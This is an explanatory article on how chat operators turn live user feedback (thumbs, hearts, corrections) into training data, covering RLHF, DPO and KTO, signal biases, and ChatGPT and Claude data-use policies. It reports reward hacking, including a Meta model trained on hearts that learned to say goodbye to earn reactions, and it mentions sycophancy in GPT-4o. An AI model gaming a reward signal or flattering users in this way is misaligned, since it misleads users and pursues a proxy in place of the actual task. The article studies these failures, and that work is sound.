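# Learning from live conversations: how feedback data are filtered, removed and used to correct a deployed model

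## How human feedback changes a chat model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model so that it gives the answers people prefer. Companies that run chat models and coding agents use it before they release a model, largely with judgements from paid annotators. Many keep using it after release with a feedback stream from their own users, which includes conversations, ratings and choices between two answers. The stream comes from the live system, which is the model currently answering users together with the instructions, filters and memory around it. Companies later use some of this material to change the model.

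When a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, sees a wrong notice period in the answer and presses thumbs-down, the product at first only saves a record of the prompt, the answer and the label, usually with the rest of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may then train on the entire conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training. Anthropic handles feedback on Claude similarly. According to its *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's ID before using it, and may use it for research and analysis as well as for training. Neither company commits to training on these conversations, so a record can stay in storage and never reach a training run.

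Pressing the feedback button does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how probable each answer is. If the user asks again in a new chat a minute later, the same model answers and is just as likely to get the notice period wrong. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how providers periodically update their models on accumulated feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT.

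### Context, memory and weights

People say that a chatbot has "learned" something in quite different situations. Suppose a user, instead of pressing the feedback button, types that the notice period is 60 days, not 30, and the next answer gets it right. The correction has become part of the context, the text that the model receives as input whenever it produces an answer. The model itself has not changed, so a new conversation starts without the correction.

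Memory is information that the product keeps outside the conversation and supplies to later ones. In ChatGPT, it can draw on saved notes, past chats, files and connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from the chat history, so a memory may remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. A newer mechanism, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", runs in the background and synthesises a memory state from many past conversations. OpenAI describes this as ChatGPT learning from those conversations, and it is learning in the everyday sense, but it produces a store of notes for personalising one user's answers. That user can review a summary of the store and correct it.

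RLHF changes the model's weights, which affects everyone who uses that version of the model, and users can't reverse the change in their settings. Changing the weights takes a training run, which produces a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), and then a release. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also use remembered information to improve its models if the user has left the training setting on. Even then, the note about the 60 days changes nothing for other users until someone trains a model on it.

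### From comparisons to a new policy

The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. Developers have since added many rounds and other kinds of training (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), but its basic structure has not changed. The recipe starts with a model that can already hold a conversation because the developer has trained it to imitate good example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.

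The developer first gives the model a prompt and samples two or more replies, which differ because generation involves chance. Ideally these are on-policy data, meaning they come from the same version of the model that is now in training. Lambert notes that for preference data people use the term loosely, for answers from the current family of models. Models phrase answers differently, so a judgement about two answers is of limited use for training a model that would rarely write either. Live traffic is attractive for this reason, since the deployed model wrote every reply in it.

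Next, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The method caught on largely because this is easier than writing an ideal answer. The preferred answer is not necessarily good. If two summaries of a contract both get the notice period wrong, the rater will still prefer one of them.

The comparisons then serve to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Developers usually take a language model, remove its final output layer and put in one that produces a single number, the reward $r$. To connect these numbers with the raters' choices they use a formula from Bradley and Terry's work of 1952. For a prompt $x$ and answers $A$ and $B$, the probability that a rater prefers $A$ is

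$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to about 73%, a gap of 2 to about 88%, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$, where the gap is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower. The comparisons the model gets wrong also change its weights the most.

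The formula uses only differences between rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 10 to the score of every answer changes no prediction, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own. The scores also lose information about how raters differ, which matters once the raters are a whole user base. A gap of 1 could mean that everyone leans mildly towards $A$, or that 73% of people always want $A$ and 27% always want $B$. Liu and colleagues count such differences among raters as one of the basic statistical difficulties of RLHF.

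Finally, the developer updates the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a rule $\pi(y \mid x)$ that gives each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability. The policy answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less. The usual algorithm in the original method, proximal policy optimization, also limits how much each update can change the policy. Because no human needs to judge these new answers, a limited number of comparisons can guide a great deal of training. OpenAI outlines the same loop for ChatGPT, except that it combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and has to decide how much each one counts.

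Maximising the reward alone would go wrong. The reward model is only dependable on answers resembling those that people compared, and a policy under enough pressure will find odd answers that it overrates. This is reward hacking: raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The standard objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

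$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they differ more. The developer chooses $\beta$, the strength of the penalty, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

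This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their point of departure:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model has two possible answers to the contract question and gives each of them half the time. The one with the right notice period has a reward of 1, the other has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The formula multiplies the better answer's probability by $e^{1/0.5} = e^2 \approx 7.39$ and the other's by $e^0 = 1$. After rescaling, the odds are 7.39 to 1, or about 88% against 12%.

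The objective, average reward minus the penalty, is highest when the policy gives the better answer 88% of the time. The reward is then 0.88 and the penalty about 0.16, which leaves 0.72. A policy that stays at 50% has no penalty, but its average reward is only 0.50. One that always gives the better answer has a reward of 1, but a penalty of about 0.35 reduces that to 0.65.

Two features of the example also apply to real systems, where training only approximates the optimum because nobody can list all possible answers. First, the policy favors the better answer more strongly than the raters did. They preferred it 73% of the time, and the model now gives it 88% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1 the two figures would have matched, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the model would almost never give the other answer. Second, the result depends heavily on the starting point. If the model had initially given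 the better answer 1% of the time, the same reward and penalty would have raised that to only about 7%.

### Learning from pairs and from single labels

Preference tuning, which covers any training that makes preferred answers more likely, does not require a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, turns the solution above around and expresses the reward through the policy: $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

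$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with larger steps when the policy still ranks the pair in the wrong order. In the contract example, a policy that gives the two answers probabilities of 88% and 12% makes the expression in the large brackets equal to 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 73%, the rate at which raters chose the better answer. DPO therefore trains toward the same policy as the longer route. It is much simpler to run, but its basic form uses a fixed set of pairs and never scores new answers during training. Lambert judges that methods that use reinforcement learning still perform better, but concedes that the advantage is hard to quantify.

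A lone thumbs-down has no partner, and for this case there is Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*. It needs only an answer and a label, desirable or undesirable. Write $\rho = \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for how much more probable the answer has become since the start, and $z_0$ for a reference point, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall. The loss for one record is

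$$\lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0))\big] \ \text{(thumbs-up)}, \qquad \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \rho))\big] \ \text{(thumbs-down)}.$$

A thumbs-up pushes the answer's probability up relative to the general drift, and a thumbs-down pushes it down. The curve flattens at both ends, so a record that the policy already fits, or contradicts very strongly, has little effect on training. This gives some protection against mislabelled records but risks ignoring correct ones that are hard to learn. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a developer correct for imbalance. With ten thumbs-downs for every thumbs-up, Ethayarajh and colleagues would weight each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times as heavily as each thumbs-down.

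KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people feel losses more keenly than gains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly presents KTO as a method in which a thumbs-down should count for more than a thumbs-up. KTO allows this, but its default is to weight the two equally. After adjusting for imbalance between the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues found it generally best to give the desirable ones slightly more weight, though they suggest the reverse for tasks like preventing toxic output.

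KTO appeared to lose little by doing without pairs in a test by Ethayarajh and colleagues, who trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on a dataset cut down to one answer per prompt. With 72% less data than the full set, KTO's answers beat the reference answers 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO with pairs. The margins of error are nearly four points each, so the result suggests that KTO did no worse than DPO, not that it did better. The experimenters took the labels from existing research datasets in which people had ranked answers, counting the preferred answer as desirable and the other as undesirable. The result is therefore good evidence that the algorithm copes with unpaired labels, but much weaker evidence that it copes with labels from users who choose when to press a button.

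The form of live feedback largely determines how a developer can use it. When ChatGPT shows a user two answers and asks which is better, the choice produces a preference pair, which suits a Bradley–Terry reward model or DPO. A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down suits KTO. It can also train a classifier that predicts whether a user would press the button, and the developer can use that prediction as one score among others. If a user supplies a corrected text, the model can be trained to imitate it through supervised fine-tuning.

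*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes Meta's system for social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which handles rankings of alternative answers separately from reactions to single answers. Annotators rank the alternatives, including answers to logged user conversations, and those rankings train the main reward models. Thumbs and other reactions go to smaller classifiers. The team kept only two of the five reactions it tried to predict, a thumbs-up and the user continuing the conversation within ten minutes. It used these to help select training examples, but left open whether to use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, because the live signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. OpenAI did add thumbs data to the rewards for GPT-4o in an April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days.

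### Terms for bad data and its removal

The thumbs-down on the contract summary may itself be a mistake, if the notice period really was 30 days and the user misread the clause. A record like that is contamination, which means unwanted material in the training data, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. Poisoning is contamination added deliberately to change what the model learns. The attacker whom Hillel and colleagues study has only an ordinary user's prompt box and rating buttons.

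Filtering removes a record before the model trains on it. Purging deletes a record from stored datasets but does not change models already trained on it. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. If the operator spots the mistaken thumbs-down before the next training run, filtering is enough. If the operator finds it a month after the run, purging will delete it from the database, but the model's weights will still produce the shifted probabilities.

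## What counts as feedback in a live conversation

Explicit feedback is a judgement of a chat model's answer that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is a judgement that the operator infers from what the user does. For example, the operator may infer that the summary was good if the user with the contract copies it into an email, or that the first answer failed if the user asks for the notice period again in different words.

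Feedback typed into the chat is harder to classify. A user who writes "No, the notice period is 60 days" is deliberately judging the answer, but is addressing the model in the hope of a better one, and the operator needs software to find the correction among ordinary messages. Researchers often call all such feedback implicit, as Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) do in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. By the definitions above, the plain complaint is explicit and only the rephrased question is implicit. Usage also varies for emoji. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call heart reactions implicit in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, although the user has to hold a finger on the message and pick the heart.

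| Signal | Kind | Usual reading | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Explicit | The answer was good or bad | Relief that the task is over; annoyance at a correct but unwelcome answer |
| Heart or other emoji | Explicit | The user was delighted | A friendly goodbye |
| Side-by-side choice | Explicit | The chosen answer is better | Both are bad; one is quicker to read |
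| Written complaint | Explicit | The answer has the stated fault | The user is mistaken, or has a personal preference |
| Regenerating the answer | Implicit | The first answer was unsatisfactory | Curiosity; a wish for several versions |
| Continuing the chat | Implicit | The answer was engaging | The answer failed and needs correcting |
| Repeating the question | Implicit | The model missed the point | The original question was unclear |
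| Keeping or undoing an edit | Implicit | The edit was right or wrong | Nobody has checked it yet; the plan changed |

The usual meaning of a signal depends on the product. In Meta's social chat characters, a user who keeps talking is probably enjoying the conversation. In a coding assistant, the same behaviour can be a bad sign. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied an assistant that Google's developers use internally. They found that conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. They also note that the share of suggestions a programmer accepts is a useful measure for autocomplete but not for chat, where there is often nothing to accept.

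### Who gives feedback

Users rate very few answers. The 372 developers in the Google study rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns in nine weeks, or 0.6%, and only 2% of conversations contained any rating. Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, give a heart to about 0.1% of messages, according to Han and colleagues. The rate was much higher for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta put on a public website in 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report that 31% of its users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that about 4.5% of its messages received one. Perhaps people who visit a research demo are more willing to help than people trying to get work done.

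*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings of Claude, describes the raters as a self-selected group whose rated conversations may differ systematically from typical ones. About 76% of the ratings were positive in October 2024 and 73% in November. In the Google study, an automatic analysis of what developers typed found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. The difference between ratings and typed messages can't explain the whole contrast, because the products and users also differ. But it probably explains some of it, since users have to say what is wrong to get a better answer and gain nothing by saying they are satisfied. An operator who looks only at ratings could therefore get a much more positive picture than one who reads only the messages.

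A rating is also weaker evidence of quality than it looks. Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge samples of BlenderBot 3's messages, and took the majority view. The crowdworkers called 90% of the messages with a thumbs-up good, but also 83% of those with no rating and 53% of those that users had flagged as nonsensical. The crowdworkers may have been wrong in some cases, since the user knew better what the question was for.

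### Turning a signal into a number

The Bradley–Terry formula turns choices between two answers into numbers for training, but typed reactions have to be interpreted first. The crudest method is to look for keywords. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), words like "incorrect" or "redo" in the user's next message count as −1, and words like "thanks" or "continue" count as up to +1. If that message has little in common with the previous exchange, the system shrinks the score because the user may have changed the subject. The system then uses the score to update its estimate of that user's preferences.

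Nam and colleagues asked a language model to grade each message on a five-point scale from extremely negative (−1) to extremely positive (+1). At first the model often mistook pasted error messages for anger, so the researchers had it pick out the part the developer had written and grade only that. The final labels matched human judgement 75% of the time, and agreement was highest for negative messages (85%) and lowest for positive ones (69%).

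Such scores exist only for answers that somebody reacted to. To score new answers, a developer trains a classifier to predict the reaction. Nie and colleagues, whose chat characters appeared in the previous section, did this for each user signal separately. The classifier reads the conversation $x$ and the answer $y$ and produces a number $u(x,y)$, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a probability. With $s = 1$ if the user gave the signal and $s = 0$ if not, the loss is

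$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,s \log \sigma(u) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u))\,\big].$$

If the classifier predicts a thumbs-up with 90% probability, the loss is 0.11 when the user gives one and 2.30 when the user does nothing. A label of zero covers everyone who did not press the button, whether they disliked the answer, liked it or never finished reading it.

### Four biases in Meta's classifiers

In a small study, the classifiers for a thumbs-up and for continued chat agreed well with the reward model trained on annotators' rankings. Nie and colleagues still judged the classifiers unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because of four biases. They describe each bias but don't say how large it is.

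Feedback can be delayed. Suppose a user asks for the notice period in a contract that has two, one for each party. The model sensibly asks which party the user represents. The user answers, receives the right figure and only then presses thumbs-up. The clarifying question made the good answer possible but received no feedback itself. A classifier trained on many such conversations favours long, definite answers over questions.

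Ending bias arises in a similar way. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the classifier learns to associate pleasantries with approval. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

The balance of positive and negative reactions also differs between kinds of chat, such as romantic role-play and image generation. If users approved of nine in ten rated answers in one and six in ten in the other, a classifier could predict reactions fairly well just by recognising the kind of chat. But it would have learned little about which of two answers to the same message is better, which is the information needed for training.

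Finally, Nie and colleagues found that the classifiers relied too heavily on the mood of the preceding conversation, and so gave the latest answer credit for earlier turns. A user who has been happy with ten messages is likely to react well to the eleventh, even if it is mediocre.

The scores therefore have a limited role in selecting training examples. A model writes several answers to a real user's message, the scores help to pick the best, and the next version trains on that one. This limits the damage from a biased score because it can only affect the choice among answers that a model has already written, whereas reinforcement learning keeps pushing the model towards whatever raises the score. The failure of one release, version 12, after too much optimisation against a reward model reinforced this caution.

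### Hearts as a reward

Another team at Meta, Han and colleagues, did use a user signal, the heart reaction, directly as a reward. They chose it because it is unambiguous, common enough in absolute numbers, and associated with people coming back. New Meta AI users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may both send more hearts and return more often.

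The team trained a classifier, P[Love], on a million conversations to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. Because hearts are so rare, the team enriched the data until 10% of the examples had one. The scores are therefore useful for comparing answers but not for forecasting how often they will receive hearts. The baseline model's average score was 2.2%, while the actual rate in live use was about 0.1%. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that had not, the classifier scored the first higher 85% of the time.

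The score was even better at comparing whole models. The researchers had ten past updates of the chat model answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in the rate of hearts recorded in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten data points, the uncertainty is considerable (a standard calculation gives a range of roughly 0.80 to 0.99), but even the lower figure would make the score a useful check before a release. However, none of the ten models had been trained to earn hearts, so the result is much weaker evidence that the score would stay accurate once it is used as a reward.

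Han and colleagues tested that too. They trained three versions of a model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but weighted the heart score at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
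| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may send many.

The "bye" row shows the reward hacking. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often send a heart as they leave. The most strongly trained model learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. It did so when a user typed gibberish, and again after each further message. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This closely resembles the ending bias that Nie and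 colleagues describe, and here its effect was measured on a live product.

The paper's introduction says the 28% gain was achieved while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but that version's helpfulness score fell by 16%. Han and colleagues consider the middle version the better balance. They also found that P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. This test suggests that an operator can use hearts to make a model warmer, but would need some other signal to check whether a factual answer, such as the length of a notice period, is right.

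### Learning from the next message

A reply such as "the notice period is 60 days, not 30" contains much more information than a thumbs-down, since it identifies the fault and supplies the correction. Training on such replies goes back at least to *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019), which described a "self-feeding chatbot". The chatbot estimated from each reply whether the user was satisfied. If the user seemed satisfied, the reply became an example for the chatbot to imitate. Otherwise, the chatbot asked "What should I have said instead?" and later trained on the answer. Imitating the user made sense because both sides were making small talk, but it would not work for an assistant, whose users mostly give instructions.

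Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither a rating nor a special question. They start from the observation that a model can usually improve its answer once it has read the user's complaint, and they use this ability to train the same model. Call the conversation so far $x$, the model's answer $y$ and the user's next message $o$. The method takes the original answer and calculates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) twice, first given only $x$ and then given $o$ as well. The difference between the logarithms is the learning signal for that token:

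$$A_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the part of the answer before token $i$. Suppose the model gave "30" a probability of 80% when it wrote the summary, but would give it only 10% after reading the user's correction. The signal for that token is $\log(0.1/0.8) \approx -2.1$, so training makes "30" less likely in this position. Most of the other words in the summary are about as probable as before, and training leaves them nearly unchanged. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer.

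In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence and complains. The method penalises the extra words and reinforces the "yes". If the next message is unrelated to the answer, as when a user receives a draft email and then asks for 27 times 4, the signal is close to zero for every word.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users had free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. The main experiment used WildFeedback, a selection of about 3% of WildChat that favours conversations with signs of feedback. It supplied 14,000 conversations in which the user had replied at least once. A second experiment used the same number of conversations drawn at random. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

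| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on selected conversations produces modest but consistent gains. With random conversations, most of the gains shrink to about a point or less, which could be chance, and the maths and coding score falls slightly. In a control experiment, the smaller Qwen3-4B started with an AlpacaEval score of 37.9. The score fell to 18.9 when the researchers trained the model simply to imitate the logged answers, but rose to 46.1 with the new method. The useful information was evidently in the users' replies rather than the answers,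 many of which came from older models.

Liu, Zhang and Choi had less success. They used a stronger model to rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint included or from scratch, and trained on the rewrites. Using the complaints helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one of longer, more complex tasks. When a reward model compared the two kinds of rewrite, it rated the one informed by the complaint higher only 19% of the time. This rose to 48% when the complaint was included in its input.

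That jump suggests that part of the problem lies in the scoring. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had two models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. The larger model dealt with the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. For the cases in which only the revision made with feedback succeeded, they asked a strong model which revision was better, allowing ties. It chose the successful revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Models seem to be worse at recognizing that an error has been fixed when they can't find the error unaided.

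The argument is plausible, but the percentages from real conversations are weaker evidence than they appear, because another language model judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem, and it agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was much better, at 0.81, for errors the researchers had planted, and feedback still raised the success rates on these, from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller.

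### Thanks, silence and mistaken corrections

Suppose the summary gives the wrong notice period and the user, who has not checked, types "thanks". The keyword method counts this as positive, and so would most human readers. The message shows that the user is satisfied, but it isn't evidence that the answer is correct. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure has this problem, since a user may be pleased with a subtly wrong answer or frustrated by a correct one. Praise can mislead in other ways too. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that messages whose answers earned praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users thank a model for going along with a request it should have refused.

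Silence expresses no judgement, so it counts as feedback only if the operator decides to treat it that way. Jin, Xu and colleagues, in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, and explain that satisfied users often leave without comment. Yet a classifier that predicts continued chat records a zero both for a user who got the right notice period and closed the app and for one who gave up in disgust. P[Love] likewise treats a missing heart as a negative example. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out conversations without a reply, about 6,000 of the 20,000 in WildFeedback. But if satisfied users are the ones who leave, the remaining conversations over-represent people who wanted something changed.

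In the last case, a user misreads the clause and insists on 60 days when the contract says 30. The feedback is explicit, sincere and specific, but wrong. In the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, it has almost no effect if the model still assigns "30" the same probability after the complaint, perhaps because the contract is in the conversation. If the complaint lowers that probability, training makes the model less likely to give the correct figure. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recognise that the success rates they report for real conversations have the same weakness, because a revision counts as successful when it does what the user asked, even if the user is wrong.

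A correction can also be right for only one person. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan has a fair complaint, but the next person to ask may want meat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model pick out the feedback that should apply to everyone asking the same question, and it kept only 47.9%. The rest may help personalise one user's answers, but would be a poor reason to change the model for everybody.

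## Which conversations may be used, and who reads them

An operator has to establish whether it may train on a conversation at all before it considers whether a user's correction is right, or right for everyone. Permission depends on the type of account, the user's settings and the kind of chat, not on how useful the conversation would be. If a lawyer corrects the notice period through an employer's ChatGPT account, the correction normally stays out of training, while even a muddled complaint from a free account can be used. The operator then filters the permitted conversations for quality and safety.

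### Personal and business accounts

OpenAI may train its models on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI does not train by default on data from business, education and healthcare workspaces, or from the API through which other companies' software uses the models. The organisation has to opt in. API customers can also choose to share feedback. Their staff then see a thumbs-down button in the Playground, a page for trying out models, and anyone who presses it can choose to send OpenAI the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

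Anthropic changed its rule on training with consumers' chats in August 2025. Before then, it used their chats only if they had opted in, according to Wheeler (2025) in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to terms of service. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users of the Free, Pro and Max plans had until 8 October to choose in a pop-up window whether to allow training. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. New users choose when they sign up. The change also applied to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, on those plans, but not to business, government or education products or the API. For users who allow training, Anthropic extended its storage period from 30 days to five years, but only for new or resumed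 chats.

Descriptions of Anthropic's current arrangement conflict. Wheeler calls it opt-out, while Anthropic's help pages refer to chats that users "choose to allow" for training. The consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors such documents, permit training "unless you opt out". Opt-out is the more accurate label because the terms set out what Anthropic may do. Still, users who had to answer Anthropic's pop-up were at least asked about training, while ChatGPT users may never have opened the settings page that contains the choice.

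Anthropic has revised its privacy policy several times since, most recently in July 2026, and its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists no further change to the training choice. In June 2026, Anthropic changed its rules for business customers that had arranged for it to store none of their data. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, they must accept 30 days of storage to use its most capable models, the Mythos class. This storage doesn't make a conversation eligible for training. Anthropic keeps the text to detect misuse that is visible only across many requests, and staff can read it only through a controlled route that logs every access.

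The main rules for personal accounts are:

| | ChatGPT (Free, Plus, Pro) | Claude (Free, Pro, Max) |
|---|---|---|
| Training setting | On by default | User chooses at sign-up or in a pop-up |
| Effect of turning it off | Excludes new conversations | Excludes old and new chats from future training |
| Private mode | Temporary chats, unless the user saves them | Incognito chats |
| Exceptions when the setting is off | Rated conversations; certain security sessions | Rated conversations; chats flagged for safety review |
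| Deleted chats | Gone within 30 days, unless already de-identified or needed for security or legal reasons | Gone from storage within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and policy reasons; not used in future training |

### What an opt-out changes

Suppose the user with the contract asks about it in March and turns off the training setting in April. OpenAI can still use the March conversation for training, because the opt-out applies only to new conversations. Archiving the chat doesn't change this, but deleting it early enough does. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or needs to keep them for security or legal reasons. A copy in a training dataset can therefore remain after the user deletes the chat.

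Anthropic's opt-out reaches further back and excludes the March chat from future training too, according to the company's page *How long do you store my data?* Anthropic detaches chats from user IDs before using them, so it presumably has some way to trace the copies it has promised to leave out, though the page doesn't describe one. Training runs already in progress still use the chat, and finished models stay as they are. This policy doesn't settle whether the law entitles anyone to have data erased from a trained model.

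As explained in the first section, rating a conversation can undo the opt-out for that conversation, though a version of OpenAI's policy page dated 13 March 2026 doesn't mention this exception. Anthropic's help pages say that the company may train on rated conversations, while its consumer terms say that it will, even after a user opts out, though not necessarily on every one.

The same exception applies to Claude's business products. Anthropic doesn't train on business conversations by default, but if someone rates an answer, it may train on the entire conversation. An employee who pastes in a confidential contract and presses thumbs-down has therefore shared the contract with Anthropic. If Claude reads the contract through a connection to Google Drive instead, the feedback includes any summary Claude writes but not the raw file. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can disable the rating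 buttons for everyone in the organisation.

As a result, a company receives almost nothing from people who opted out except the conversations they rated, and the previous section showed how untypical rated conversations can be. Business users are largely missing too, so a correction that would be routine in a law firm could be rare in the data only because law firms tend to have business accounts.

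Some exceptions don't depend on ratings. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat for safety review, the company may use it to train models for its Safeguards team, which works on detecting misuse. Anthropic keeps chats that break its usage policy for up to two years, and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive security work, even if the account's main training setting is off. OpenAI also has separate controls for voice recordings and for the wider coding environments that its agent Codex works in, so a programmer who turns off the main ChatGPT setting hasn't necessarily opted out of sharing those environments.

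### Project Lily

People read some of the eligible conversations. In September, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers, work that OpenAI internally calls Project Lily (Cox, 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'*). The evidence included leaked internal documents and real prompts.

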